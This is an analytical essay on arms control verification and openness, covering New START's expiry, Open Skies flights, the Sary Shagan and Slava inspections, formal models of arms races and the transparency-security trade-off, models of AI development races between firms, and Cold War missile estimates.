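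On 21 February 2023 Russia suspended its participation in New START. It said it would keep to the treaty's limits but stopped declaring its forces, and the United States then withheld its own data. The treaty allowed only one extension, which the parties had already used, and it expired on 5 February 2026.

Satellites still show each side the other's silos, submarines and bomber bases. But neither side can see how many warheads are under a missile's nose cone, and many American and Russian missiles can carry more than they do. Lewis and Stein, two American arms control specialists, say in *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026) that the US Navy could load more warheads as its submarines return to port, and that the Russians would not know. The Navy also disabled four of the 24 missile tubes on each submarine to meet New START's limits, probably in a way it can reverse.

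Uncertainty about Russia's arsenal has returned, and so have worst-case estimates. Schneider (2026), of the hawkish National Institute for Public Policy, argues that Russia may have used the absence of inspections to load more warheads, and that it may have thousands more nuclear weapons than most Western analysts estimate. The State Department, reporting on 2024, thought any excess over the limit was small. Ten inspections a year would have been a fairly good test of whether Russia was loading warheads on a large scale. Without them, Schneider's argument is hard to refute, but the lack of inspections is not evidence for it.

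Before the treaty expired, President Vladimir Putin offered to keep its numerical limits for another year, without inspections. Russia says the United States never replied. In February 2026 there were reports of an informal deal to respect the limits for six months, but American officials denied it. DeCamp (2026), in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, wrote in late September that talks on a replacement had not begun and that there was no sign of extra warheads or launchers on either side. The lack of signs is fairly reassuring about launchers but means little for warheads, because extra warheads would probably go undetected.

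In November 2026 there was still no successor. Perry World House (2026), a research institute at the University of Pennsylvania, cites Russia's war in Ukraine and American worries about China's growing arsenal as key reasons efforts to extend the arrangement failed. The United States wants China in any new treaty. China refuses because its arsenal is much smaller, and Russia says Britain and France should then join too. China has never declared how many warheads it has, so talks that included it would have to start roughly where the SALT talks did, with one side's estimates of the other's forces.

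## Open Skies flights and invited visits

Treaty inspectors check whether a state has kept within an agreed limit. A government can also let a rival look at its forces when there is no limit to check, hoping to calm fears about them. Diplomats call this a confidence-building measure, which is a step that reduces uncertainty without limiting weapons, such as an invited visit or notice of an exercise. The host of a visit knows when the observers are coming and usually accompanies them. The advance notice gives the host time to hide things, but neither side can easily deny afterwards what both of them saw.

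### The offer of 1955

At a summit in Geneva in July 1955, President Dwight Eisenhower offered to let Soviet aircraft photograph all of the United States if American aircraft could do the same over the Soviet Union. In his *Statement on Disarmament Presented at the Geneva Conference* (1955), he also proposed that each country give the other "a complete blueprint" of its military establishments. The plan soon became known as Open Skies. American diplomats worked out the details that August. Each side would list its military plants and its units, with their strength and location, and the two sides would exchange each type of information at the same time. Observers on the ground would spot-check the lists, and every reconnaissance flight would carry an official from the host country.

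*Open Skies* (Boulden 1990) explains that the offer was partly a test. The experts who recommended it believed that the United States was ahead in most kinds of military strength but might lose its lead within five years. If Moscow refused inspection, Washington could conclude that the Soviets were not serious about disarmament and spend heavily to stay ahead.

The Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, said the proposal seemed to have merit. Later that day Khrushchev told Eisenhower that it was an espionage plot. Soviet diplomats later objected that the plan would not remove a single weapon and that it left out American bases in other countries. The point about bases was fair, since American bombers used allied airfields much closer to Soviet territory. Bulganin also argued that either country was large enough to conceal anything.

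Moscow also had more to lose, because it kept much more secret. The Congressional Research Service's *The Open Skies Treaty* (2021) reports that Soviet leaders refused partly because they believed the United States would gain more from the flights. Photographs would have shown American planners where Soviet bases were and how little was on them. A few flights over Soviet airfields would probably have exposed that month's Bison fly-past in Moscow as a trick. This is an example of the transparency-security trade-off, in which access sufficient to prove a claim may also reveal weaknesses that a rival can exploit.

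Khrushchev's son recalled in American Heritage that the Soviet refusal of Open Skies made Western negotiators suspect the Soviet Union of hiding something very dangerous. In 1956 the Americans suggested a trial in a zone of 20,000 to 30,000 square miles with no sensitive installations, but the Soviets objected to that as well. That July, American U-2s began photographing Soviet territory without permission.

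### The lasers at Sary Shagan

Thirty years later Soviet officials faced the same choice over Sary Shagan, their antimissile test range in Kazakhstan. In the 1985 edition of *Soviet Military Power*, the Pentagon stated that the Soviets had two ground-based lasers capable of attacking satellites. It printed a drawing of a domed building firing a white beam into the sky (Hoffman, 2010, *The Glasnost tours*). American officials used the claim to argue for the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), President Reagan's programme to develop missile defences.

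Yevgeny Velikhov, a senior Soviet physicist, knew the lasers were far too weak for this. In a *Reference note* of February 1987, he urged Soviet leaders to invite five to eight American scientists and journalists to see them. The Communist Party's defence-industry staff advised against it in a *Reference Note On the proposal of comrade Y. P. Velikhov*. They thought equipment from the early 1970s would suggest "either our extreme backwardness or insincerity", and predicted that Americans would accuse the Russians of showing old machines and hiding the good ones. Their key objection was that the Soviet Union had no reason to prove it lacked a means of countering SDI. The leadership turned Velikhov down within a week.

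He got permission two years later, after Moscow had already let American congressmen see the Krasnoyarsk radar. On 8 July 1989 he took a group of Americans to Sary Shagan. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental organisation that favoured arms control, had helped arrange the trip. The table compares the Pentagon's claims with the visitors' fact sheets, *Sary Shagan and Kyshtym* (1989), and with the paper on which Soviet leaders had based their refusal, *About the proposal of comrade Y. P. Velikhov* (1987).

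| | Pentagon, 1985 | Visitors, 1989 | Soviet leaders' paper, 1987 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Attacking satellites | Laser radar research, according to the hosts | Measuring the paths of spacecraft; perfecting guidance for anti-satellite weapons |
| Strongest laser for use against space targets | "High-energy" | 20 kilowatts, with 1–2 reaching the mirror that aimed the beam | Up to 5 kilowatts |
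| State of the equipment | Already able to attack satellites | 1960s computer technology; had never tracked a satellite continuously | Obsolete |

The visitors concluded that the laser would have to be 1,000 times more powerful to damage a satellite in orbit. They also saw an empty underground hall, perhaps 70 metres long, which Soviet engineers had built around 1970 for a much stronger laser and then abandoned.

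The Pentagon did not change its estimate. Four days after the visit, a spokesman said the lasers could significantly damage a satellite, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet 'Star Wars' Laser Facility Still Poses Threat, Pentagon Says* (1989). The Pentagon was then requesting $94.5 million for similar American weapons and cited the Soviet capability as a reason. Frank Gaffney, a former Pentagon official, complained that the group had taken a "snapshot" of one part of a much larger programme.

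Gaffney's reply, which the party staff had predicted almost exactly, was partly right. The leaders' paper lists another laser at the range, for air defence, with a power of about 0.7 megawatts. It was some 35 times as powerful as the strongest laser in the visitors' fact sheets, which omit it. The hosts had also been less than frank in describing everything as radar research. But Soviet leaders wrote the paper for themselves and had no reason to understate their own lasers in it, and it confirms that the two systems meant for space were weak and out of date. The Pentagon's 1985 claim was wrong. Gaffney's wider suspicion was harder to answer, because a tour of two buildings could reveal little about the rest of the country.

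### The warhead on the Slava

Three days before the Sary Shagan visit, American scientists boarded the Soviet cruiser Slava off Yalta to measure radiation from a nuclear warhead. The Soviet government wanted to limit nuclear cruise missiles on ships. The US government, which was ahead in such missiles, said nobody could verify a limit, and it opposed the experiment. The US Navy also refused on principle to say which of its ships carried nuclear weapons.

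The Soviet crew had emptied 15 of the ship's 16 cruise missile tubes. The Americans placed a detector on top of the loaded tube, about 70 centimetres from the centre of the warhead. Radioactive materials give off gamma rays at characteristic energies, so the detector could identify what was inside without anyone opening the missile. *The Black Sea Experiment* (Fetter, von Hippel and colleagues, 1990) reports that about ten minutes of readings showed clear signals from uranium-235 and plutonium-239, the essential ingredients of a nuclear weapon. A Soviet team in a helicopter detected neutrons from the warhead as far as 76 metres away, though another team, on a passing landing ship, found nothing.

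The Soviets had feared that the Americans would learn too much about the warhead's design. The scientists learned that the uranium was highly enriched and that some of it had come from reactor fuel, but they did not learn the warhead's explosive power. Cochran, who led the American team, conceded in *Black Sea Experiment Only a Start* (1989) that several readings a few centimetres apart might have shown whether the weapon had two stages, and how far apart they were. For real inspections, he suggested an instrument that would report only whether certain signals were present. An inspector could then confirm that a warhead was there and learn almost nothing else, which would make the trade-off between verification and secrecy much less severe.

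A hidden warhead would be harder to find than this one, which was in an unshielded tube on an open deck. American officials objected that a navy could shield its warheads, put them below deck or leave them on shore until a crisis. Cochran accepted that radiation detectors would not be enough and proposed adding seals on the missile tubes and checks in port. The two governments never set up such a system. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush ordered nuclear cruise missiles off American ships without any inspection, and Gorbachev soon announced a similar step.

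### Notice of exercises

An army on exercise can look much like an army about to attack. In the Stockholm agreement of September 1986, the United States, Canada and 33 European states, including the Soviet Union, promised 42 days' notice of any exercise in Europe with at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks. If at least 17,000 troops took part, the host had to invite observers from all the other states. A government with doubts could demand an inspection, and each state had to accept up to three a year. The Vienna Documents, which followed from 1990, lowered the thresholds to 9,000 troops for notice and 13,000 for observers, and added a yearly exchange of data on forces. They did not require advance notice of exercises that were a surprise to the troops taking part, and Russia held very large ones. The Wilson Quarterly (2021) described the provisions as outdated and in need of revision since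 2011. In February 2022 Ukraine used the latest version to ask Russia to explain its troops near the Ukrainian border. Russia did not answer, and invaded later that month.

### How an Open Skies flight worked

Bush revived Eisenhower's Open Skies idea in May 1989. The United States, Canada and 22 European states signed the Open Skies Treaty in March 1992. It took effect in January 2002 and eventually had 34 members.

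Every autumn the parties negotiated who would fly over whom. Each had one quota for flights it could make and another for flights it had to accept. According to SWP, a Berlin research institute, the quota was 42 a year for the United States, 42 for Russia and Belarus together, and 12 for countries such as France and Germany.

The observing state gave at least 72 hours' notice before its team arrived. The team then presented a flight plan with the route and altitude. The host could ask for changes because of weather or flight safety, but it could not close any area. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Pentagon body that handled American participation, notes that hosts could not restrict flights on national security grounds, so even the White House was open to observation. The visitors usually brought their own aircraft, and officials from the host country flew with them.

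The treaty allowed ordinary cameras, video, infrared scanners and radar, though by 2021 the parties were using only ordinary cameras and video. The cameras could resolve objects no smaller than 30 centimetres, which is enough to tell a tank from a lorry but not to study the tank's electronics. Specialists from the other parties examined each aircraft and its cameras before approving them. After a flight, the observing and observed states both kept copies of the pictures, and any other party could buy a set.

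Hosts had three days' notice of a flight, which was long enough to suspend a sensitive exercise or move small equipment indoors. The flights were therefore more useful for observing airfields, depots and large bodies of troops than for catching a host by surprise.

### What the flights added to satellites

Most of the parties to the treaty had no observation satellites. The flights gave them their own evidence, so they did not have to trust an ally's description of pictures they could not see. American satellites could show more than these aircraft, and when the United States signed the treaty, most analysts expected to learn little from it.

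The pictures were also unclassified, and because both sides had copies, neither could plausibly call them forgeries. BITS (2019), another Berlin research group, stresses this "undisputed authenticity". With such a picture, the CIA could have justified its lower Bison figures to a suspicious Congress in 1956. An authentic picture can still mislead, as Powell's photographs of Taji did, though nobody disputed that they were real. In 2014 Ukraine invited extra flights to help monitor its border with Russia.

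Some American military and intelligence officials thought that the flights helped Russia spy. They warned that better cameras might make up for the weakness of Russia's satellites, and the Trump administration said that Moscow had "weaponized" the treaty to target critical infrastructure, according to The Moscow Times' *The Open Skies Treaty* (2021). This is compatible with the complaint that the flights merely duplicated satellites, because Russia could learn from the flights even if the United States did not. In 1955 the Soviet Union had objected that such flights would help the United States spy.

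The espionage argument is still fairly weak. Russia had to use cameras within the treaty's limits, and commercial satellites offered sharper pictures to anyone who could pay. The Council on Foreign Relations acknowledges that digital cameras, even with filters, produced better images than the film used in 1992. But the United States made nearly three times as many flights over Russia as Russia made over the United States. The duplication argument is much weaker if one counts what the allies learned as well as what American analysts learned.

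### Two withdrawals

By October 2019 the parties had made 1,500 flights, but they had been arguing for years about two restricted areas. Russia limited how far aircraft could fly over Kaliningrad, its heavily armed exclave between Poland and Lithuania. It also kept them out of a strip along its border with Abkhazia and South Ossetia, two regions of Georgia that it recognises as independent. The treaty bars flights within ten kilometres of a country that is not a member, so Russia was using the rule to press its claim that the two regions were countries. Washington declared Russia in violation and placed reversible restrictions on Russian flights in return, as the Deep Cuts Commission's *How to fix, preserve and strengthen the Open Skies Treaty* recounts.

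The United States left the Open Skies Treaty on 22 November 2020, despite its European allies' objections. Russia could no longer fly over American territory, but American allies could still fly over Russia. Moscow demanded that the allies promise in writing not to pass the pictures to Washington and to let Russia observe American bases in Europe. Graef's *The withdrawal of Russia from the Treaty on Open Skies* reports that sixteen European states rejected the ultimatum but offered to keep talking. The Biden administration decided in May 2021 not to rejoin, and Russia left on 18 December. Russia's complaint about the pictures was reasonable, but its tight deadline suggests that it was not trying very hard to stay.

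The remaining 32 parties still have a treaty but few places they need to observe. Almost a third of all flights had gone over Russia and Belarus, and NATO members do not use their quotas on each other. At the end of 2021 only eight parties had approved, sensor-equipped aircraft, and they had not agreed on quotas for the next year. Russia's invasion then closed Ukrainian airspace, and Finland and Sweden joined NATO. The treaty's commission still meets in Vienna, and the German Federal Foreign Office's arms control report for 2025 includes a table of that year's Open Skies activities. Commercial satellites now produce many of the pictures that governments can publish. In the winter of 2021–22, newspapers used such pictures to show Russian forces gathering around Ukraine.

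## When more information calms a race and when it does not

Satellites, data exchanges and inspections can correct a government's false belief about a rival. Whether the government then buys fewer weapons depends on how much that belief was driving its purchases. In the 1930s the British meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson wrote equations in which each state arms in response to the other. A simplified version shows how much a correction could achieve.

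### Two states that react to each other

Suppose each state builds 10 units of weapons for reasons of its own, plus 0.6 units for every unit it believes its rival has. If both overestimate each other by the same fraction e, each side's force x settles where

x = 10 + 0.6(1 + e)x, which gives x = 10 / (1 − 0.6(1 + e))

With accurate beliefs, e is zero and both sides settle at 25. If each overestimates the other by 30 percent, both settle at about 45, roughly 80 percent higher. The effect is larger than the error because each side builds more in response to its mistake, which gives the other more to react to. Starting from 25, each believes the other has 32.5 and builds up to 29.5. Each then believes the other has about 38 and builds up to 33, and the buildup continues in smaller steps until both reach about 45.

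If the overestimate is 70 percent, each side adds 1.02 units for every real unit the other has, and there is no stable level. From 25 both go to 35.5, then 46, then 57, in slightly larger steps. A stable level exists only if the overestimate is below two-thirds, the point at which each side matches the other's real weapons one for one. A real government would run out of money, so the result means only that nothing but the budget stops the race. The American bomber forecasts of 1956 and 1957 were several times too high, far above this limit, yet the United States did not keep buying bombers until it ran out of money. Eisenhower either discounted the forecasts or responded to them less strongly than in the model.

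The strength of the response matters as much as the size of the error.

| Units built for each unit a state thinks its rival has | Accurate beliefs | Both 30% too high | Both 70% too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 12.5 | 13.5 | 15 |
| 0.4 | 17 | 21 | 31 |
| 0.6 | 25 | 45 | no stable level |

In the top row, a government's arming does not respond to its rival, so better information about the rival changes nothing. The government may be buying missiles to satisfy its air force, keep factories open or cover a fixed list of targets, so a photograph of the rival's empty launch pads would not reduce its spending. Whether American and Soviet purchases after 1961 were closer to the top row or the bottom row is a historical question.

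If both sides underestimate each other by 30 percent, they settle at about 17, below the 25 that accurate beliefs would produce. A satellite that corrects an underestimate therefore increases race pressure, and American estimates of Soviet missiles were too low for much of the 1960s. Correcting only one side's overestimate helps a good deal. If one state still overestimates by 30 percent and the other is accurate, they settle at about 33 and 30, compared with 45 when both overestimate and 25 when neither does.

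### Where openness fails or does harm

In the reaction model, only numbers matter, and a smaller rival force is always reassuring. Real observation reveals more than numbers, and the observer may respond in ways other than building less. Information can even have negative value when others react to it, an idea that *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) attributes to the economist Thomas Schelling.

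Observation can reveal that a rival really is ahead, as Sputnik did in October 1957. According to *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), Washington had until then underestimated the Soviet satellite programme, and Eisenhower had not put much emphasis on the speed of his own. Anyone with a radio could confirm the Soviet success. The United States hurried its programme and launched a satellite about four months later. With no threat inflation to correct, accurate information started the race.

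Observation can also expose a weakness. Once a rival sees through a state's bluff, the bluff no longer protects that state, which may then build the weapons it had pretended to have. In the reaction model, the stronger side relaxes when it learns the truth, but a real state might instead exploit its advantage.

Observation also helps the observer find targets, as Khrushchev complained. The observed side may respond by hiding its missiles, moving them around or building extra ones so that some would survive an attack. The same photograph can therefore lead the observing side to build fewer weapons and the observed side to build more.

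This is most likely when only one side can observe the other. The observed state bears all the risk of exposure and still has to guess about its rival. One-sided observation looks good in the arithmetic above only because the model leaves out what the better-informed state might do with its knowledge.

### The transparency-security trade-off

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, use these dangers to explain why rivals so seldom agree to limit weapons. Two states could usually keep the same balance of power with fewer weapons on both sides, and save money. The common explanation for why they don't is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman find this incomplete, because a state can make cheating visible by letting inspectors in, and they ask why it would refuse.

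In their model, one state could arm in secret, and the other could respond with war, sanctions or more weapons of its own. For a deal to work, monitoring must catch cheating often enough that the first state prefers to comply. But it must not give the second state so much useful information that it would rather attack or outbuild its rival than keep the deal.

In slightly simplified notation, the transparency requirement is

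δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

λ is the chance that one period of secret work produces the weapon, and τ is the chance that the other side detects work that has not yet succeeded. S is what the two states together save by having a deal, G is what a cheating state gains by having the weapon instead of facing punishment, and k is the cost of the work. The factor δ, a little below 1, makes future gains count for less than present ones. The left side is the cheating state's expected loss, and the right side is its expected gain.

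In an invented example without discounting, S is 10, G is 40 and k is 1. If secret work has a 10 percent chance of success in each period, monitoring must detect it at least 22 percent of the time. With a 20 percent chance of success, the required detection rate rises to about 63 percent.

The security requirement also limits how high the detection rate can be. As inspectors see more, the monitoring state's prospects in a war or an arms race improve, and at some point it does better by breaking the deal. Suppose that happens at a detection rate of 50 percent. The states can then agree to limit the slower weapon, with a detection rate anywhere between 22 and 50 percent. They can't agree to limit the faster one, even though both would gain from a deal, because any inspection strict enough to deter cheating would reveal too much.

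Small weapons that a state can make quickly, or that resemble civilian goods, increase the amount of inspection needed because they are harder to find. Other secrets at the same site reduce the amount of inspection a state will accept. If a state's satellites and spies already detect enough from outside, the two sides need no inspectors and the problem does not arise. The model also implies that a deal would always be possible if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, however tempting it was to cheat.

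That last result depends on monitors never raising a false alarm. Coe and Vaynman say a modest rate of false alarms would not change their conclusions much, though it would make deals harder to sustain. False alarms seem to be a real limitation, since American analysts during the Cold War misread launch-control posts as extra missile silos and a rocket test station as a beam weapon.

#### Iraq, 1990 to 2003

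Saddam Hussein's government had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It kept obstructing inspectors, which senior American officials took as a sign that it was hiding weapons. Coe and Vaynman, who draw heavily on research by the political scientist Gregory Koblentz, argue that Saddam obstructed inspectors mainly to protect himself.

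The United States was trying to help Saddam's opponents overthrow him. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Saddam's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, so a thorough search had to include them, but he also lived there. The Special Security Office was responsible for both concealing the weapons programmes and guarding Saddam. Almost all the obstructed visits involved such sites. In captured recordings of Saddam's meetings, officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

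This is the strongest of the three cases, because inspectors could hardly have checked the weapons without also learning how Saddam protected himself. But Coe and Vaynman go too far in denying that Iraq obstructed inspectors because it had something to hide. By their own account, Iraq concealed parts of its nuclear programme and most of its biological programme for years after the 1991 Gulf War. The United States learned of these only when Saddam's son-in-law defected.

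#### The powers between the world wars

The Washington and London naval treaties limited large warships but did not provide for inspection. A battleship took years to build in an open dockyard, and spies and newspapers could follow the work. British officials thought they could count ships and measure their guns without inspection.

The same governments discussed limits on armies and air forces and agreed on none. Factories could switch from airliners to bombers, and countries with conscription could call up trained men quickly. Inspectors could probably have dealt with these problems, since the Allies had supervised German disarmament closely after 1919 and even the French thought it had worked. But Britain did not want inspectors at home. In 1932 the Admiralty warned that some stocks of war material had fallen "to a dangerously low level", which was acceptable only while other countries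 did not know. France was relying on a British promise of help against Germany, and might have stopped believing in it if it had known about the shortages. American officials similarly feared that the Japanese would learn too much about the defences of the Philippines.

In this case, an honest inspection would have worried a friend as well as encouraged an enemy. The naval treaties also show that a deal covering only what outsiders can see can have limited effect. They held down spending on large warships until the mid-1930s, while other kinds of arming continued.

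#### The superpowers

A 1951 CIA study already described the trade-off. More thorough inspection would leave the Soviets less room to conceal weapons but would also reveal more American secrets. Coe and Vaynman compare two pairs of negotiations. In one pair, a proposed freeze on nuclear forces failed in 1964, but the SALT I talks succeeded a few years later, after satellites had improved enough to check missile silos without inspectors.

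The other comparison is between two rounds of talks on intermediate-range missiles. In the early 1980s both sides feared that inspections anywhere at any time would expose their factories. After 1985 the Americans narrowed their demand to one missile plant and devised a sensor that could show whether a missile leaving the plant was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles. Soviet leaders concluded that their generals opposed inspection mostly to hide waste and incompetence.

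That Soviet conclusion partly supports the theory, because a deal followed once leaders thought inspection was safe. But Coe and Vaynman measure the severity of the trade-off by what officials believed, and officials who dislike a treaty have good reason to exaggerate what inspectors might see. Gorbachev also wanted to cut military spending, which would have made a deal more attractive whatever inspectors might see. The trade-off probably explains which limits were possible better than it explains when leaders became willing to accept them.

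### When doubt takes the place of weapons

Baliga and Sjöström (2008), in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, argue that secrecy can restrain arming. In their model, a large power faces a small one that may have acquired advanced weapons. The small power decides whether to try to acquire them and then whether to admit inspectors, and the large power decides whether to attack. The large power's leader may be a dove who never attacks, a hawk who always does, or an opportunist who attacks only if the small power seems unarmed.

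Suppose the chances are 40 percent dove, 50 percent opportunist and 10 percent hawk. If inspections reveal everything, the small power faces a 60 percent risk of attack when unarmed and only 10 percent when armed, so it has a strong reason to arm. If nobody can see whether it is armed, the risk of attack is the same either way. Acquiring weapons in secret then deters no one and helps only in fighting off an attack, so the small power has less reason to arm. Doubt about whether it is armed also deters some opportunists.

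In Baliga and Sjöström's model, even a small power that has weapons may prefer to say nothing about them. The model assumes that a few leaders are "crazy" and might, for example, give weapons to terrorists, so a leader who reveals an arsenal risks looking like one of them and provoking an attack. Without that risk, a small power with weapons would want to show them, everyone would then take silence for weakness, and a policy of silence might collapse.

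The result holds only for a middle range of weapon costs. If weapons are expensive enough, the small power would not build them even if inspections would reveal that it was unarmed, so inspections are plainly better. If weapons are cheap, it will probably build them with or without inspections, and opportunists, at least, would prefer to know whether it has them. In the middle range, every type of large-power leader is better off with ambiguity. The small power may not be, because some opportunists will gamble and attack it when it is armed.

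The model assumes perfect inspectors who cost almost nothing. This makes the argument stronger, since ambiguity can be the better choice even when ideal inspection is available. The model's other assumptions limit where the argument applies. The large power cannot promise to leave an unarmed state alone, and the small power gets no prestige from having weapons. Most important for an arms race, the large power's arsenal is fixed. It can attack or hold back, but it can't respond to doubt by building more weapons, which is what the United States did when Khrushchev exaggerated his missile force. Baliga and Sjöström's argument therefore fits a weak state that fears invasion much better than it fits two rivals of similar strength.

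Baliga and Sjöström use Iraq as an example, citing a report that Saddam refused to remove all doubt about his weapons because he thought doing so would encourage his enemies to attack. Coe and Vaynman disagree, citing Koblentz's finding that no evidence supports this explanation and much contradicts it. Iraq's obstruction concentrated on Saddam's palaces and bodyguards, which favours Coe and Vaynman, since a leader who wanted to create general doubt had no special reason to focus there. But either motive would have made full openness dangerous for him, and an American promise not to exploit it would have been hard to believe.

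### Races that trade safety for speed

In a race to develop a new technology, a state can gain time by taking fewer precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its safety level is the chance of avoiding a disaster that ruins everyone. The enmity e measures how much a team minds losing, from 0, where it doesn't care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as the disaster.

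With public information, every team knows every team's capability. The leader goes just fast enough to make it pointless for the runner-up to cut more corners, so it sets its safety level at its lead divided by e. At full enmity (e = 1), a lead of 0.3 gives a safety level of 30 percent and a 70 percent chance of disaster, while a lead of 1 or more allows complete safety. With private information, a team knows only its own capability, and the weaker it is, the more risk it takes. With no information, teams don't know even their own capability, so all choose the same safety level. The table applies the formulas in Armstrong and colleagues to two teams.

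| Enmity | μ | Disaster risk, no information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

According to the paper's summary, the danger increases the more teams know, but the formulas support this only in part. The race is always safest when teams know nothing. Whether public or private information is safer depends on the setting. Public information is safer in two of the six rows, where enmity is moderate and capability differences are small. When capability matters a great deal, public information is worse, because the danger arises whenever the two teams are close in capability. With private information, a reckless team wins only if both teams are weak, which is rarer.

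The safest case, in which no team knows its own capability, is also the least realistic. Armstrong and colleagues argued in 2013 that it was plausible because researchers knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be to build. Companies now constantly test their own models and cannot return to that ignorance, so the useful comparison is between private and public information.

Emery-Xu and colleagues question another assumption, that the team with the highest score always wins. They give the weaker side some chance:

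chance of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead))

Here the lead is the difference between the two scores, and m is the decisiveness of the race. With a lead of 0.25, the leader wins 56 percent of the time when m is 1 and 82 percent when m is 6. As m approaches infinity, the leader always wins, as in the earlier model. At the plotted values (μ of 1.44 and enmity of 0.9), public information is safer than private information until m reaches about 6, and riskier above that.

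Learning each other's capabilities leads states to compete less if they are far apart, but to cut corners on safety if they are close. When luck plays a large part in who wins, cutting corners gains too little to be worth the danger, so the calming effect is stronger. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that luck matters more early in a race, when nobody knows which approach will work, and less near the end. If so, openness about capabilities becomes more dangerous as the goal gets closer.

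Even this result is fairly fragile. If the race is perfectly decisive at the same plotted values, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give a risk of about 49 percent with either private or public information, so the penalty for openness almost disappears. A wide gap does not always calm a race either. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, avoids a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. But Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a model by Stafford and co-authors in which a wider gap increases the risk when the rivals are bitter enemies.

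Emery-Xu and colleagues use four historical cases to illustrate their theory, but do not test it. Sputnik, a public success in a close contest, fits well. South Africa also fits, having built six nuclear weapons in secret by 1990 without starting a race with its rivals. The missile gap fits less well. They suggest the Soviet Union might have prevented a dangerous race by credibly revealing how few ICBMs it had. American satellites revealed the small number in 1961, yet the United States had over 1,000 ICBMs by 1965. The model is also about how carefully states develop a technology, so it is little help in explaining how many missiles they then buy.

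Both models leave out agreements. Each side chooses its level of safety once and cannot make slowing down conditional on the other side doing the same. Two papers by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh add this possibility. In them, how quickly a side could detect that its rival had broken an agreement matters more than how far ahead the rival is.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up or pause at any time. Both face a risk of disaster whenever the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety research. If each firm can see what the other is doing, they can sometimes hold each other to a safe pace, because each would respond if the other sped up. When capabilities stay hidden until release, a firm can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. The longer that delay, the harder it is to keep both firms at a safe pace.

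*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies firms that can stop for good and finds a similar danger in slow detection. If a firm cannot expect its rival to notice that it has stopped and follow soon enough, both may race until disaster is certain. But somewhat faster detection can make things worse when each firm is only moderately confident that the other is rational. A firm that expects to learn quickly that its rival has stopped is tempted to wait for the rival to stop first, and this can destroy an equilibrium in which both would have stopped at once. Stopping early becomes stable again only when detection is faster still.

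## Did openness reduce race pressure in the Cold War?

Openness could have reduced race pressure by making each side's estimates more accurate, leading governments to buy fewer weapons, or making crises rarer. The evidence is good for estimates, mixed for weapons and thin for crises. Muszyński-Sulima (2023), in *Cold War in Space*, notes that Russian archives on military satellites remain mostly closed, so historians know much more about what satellite photographs changed in Washington than in Moscow.

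Satellites were the main reason American counts of Soviet missiles became accurate after 1961, but other changes helped. Radar tracking had already shown fewer Soviet missile tests than analysts expected. The Defense Intelligence Agency opened in October 1961 and gradually took over much of the work of the service intelligence branches, including the one that had produced the highest missile numbers. Some estimates improved with little help from photographs. In WGBH's *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise*, Robert McNamara recalls that in the early 1950s the Western allies thought the Soviet Union could put 175 divisions into combat. A decade later, largely by comparing manpower and equipment, his analysts concluded that many of those divisions were far below full strength.

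Forecasts of Soviet missile numbers stayed poor. *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* projected 600 to 700 Soviet ICBM launchers in fiscal year 1968, above the 514 to 582 that the agencies had forecast in 1965. Even the higher projection was a little low. The Soviets had more than doubled their force in 1967, to over 700, according to *Moscow Sees Nuclear Parity* (2016), a reprinted 1968 news script.

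### A thousand Minuteman missiles

If accurate information led to less arming, the effect should appear in the American missile programme after the lower estimate of September 1961. Within days of that estimate, McNamara sent the White House his recommendations in *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy*. He estimated that the Soviets had 25 to 50 ICBM launchers. He still wanted 900 Minutemen, a new American ICBM, in scattered underground silos by mid-1967 and 1,000 by mid-1968, plus 100 mobile ones.

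McNamara gave several reasons. Missiles took years to build, so he compared his programme with the future Soviet force, which he expected to reach 200 to 400 ICBMs by mid-1964. The Air Force expected about 850. He also had a list of 1,350 to 2,200 targets for 1967, including 400 to 1,100 hardened Soviet missile sites, although he had no evidence that the Soviets were hardening any missiles. He assumed the Soviets would attack first and the surviving American missiles would have to destroy military targets as well as cities. He also thought a large Soviet lead in ICBMs would make Moscow more aggressive.

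Kennedy's advisers saw that the new intelligence weakened this case. General Maxwell Taylor, in *Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to President Kennedy, November 13*, reported that most officials who had reviewed the plan thought it exceeded any purely military need. They also wondered whether it would lead Moscow to build more. But 600 Minutemen were already on order, and Taylor expected the administration would have to work hard to change a widespread public belief that security required ever more missiles.

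The Kennedy administration had stopped believing in the missile gap before the decisive photographs arrived. McNamara's deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, told WGBH that officials had concluded by February or March 1961 that the gap favoured the United States. Kennedy still asked Congress on 28 March for 150 more silo-based Minuteman missiles, partly to replace other missiles he was cancelling or postponing.

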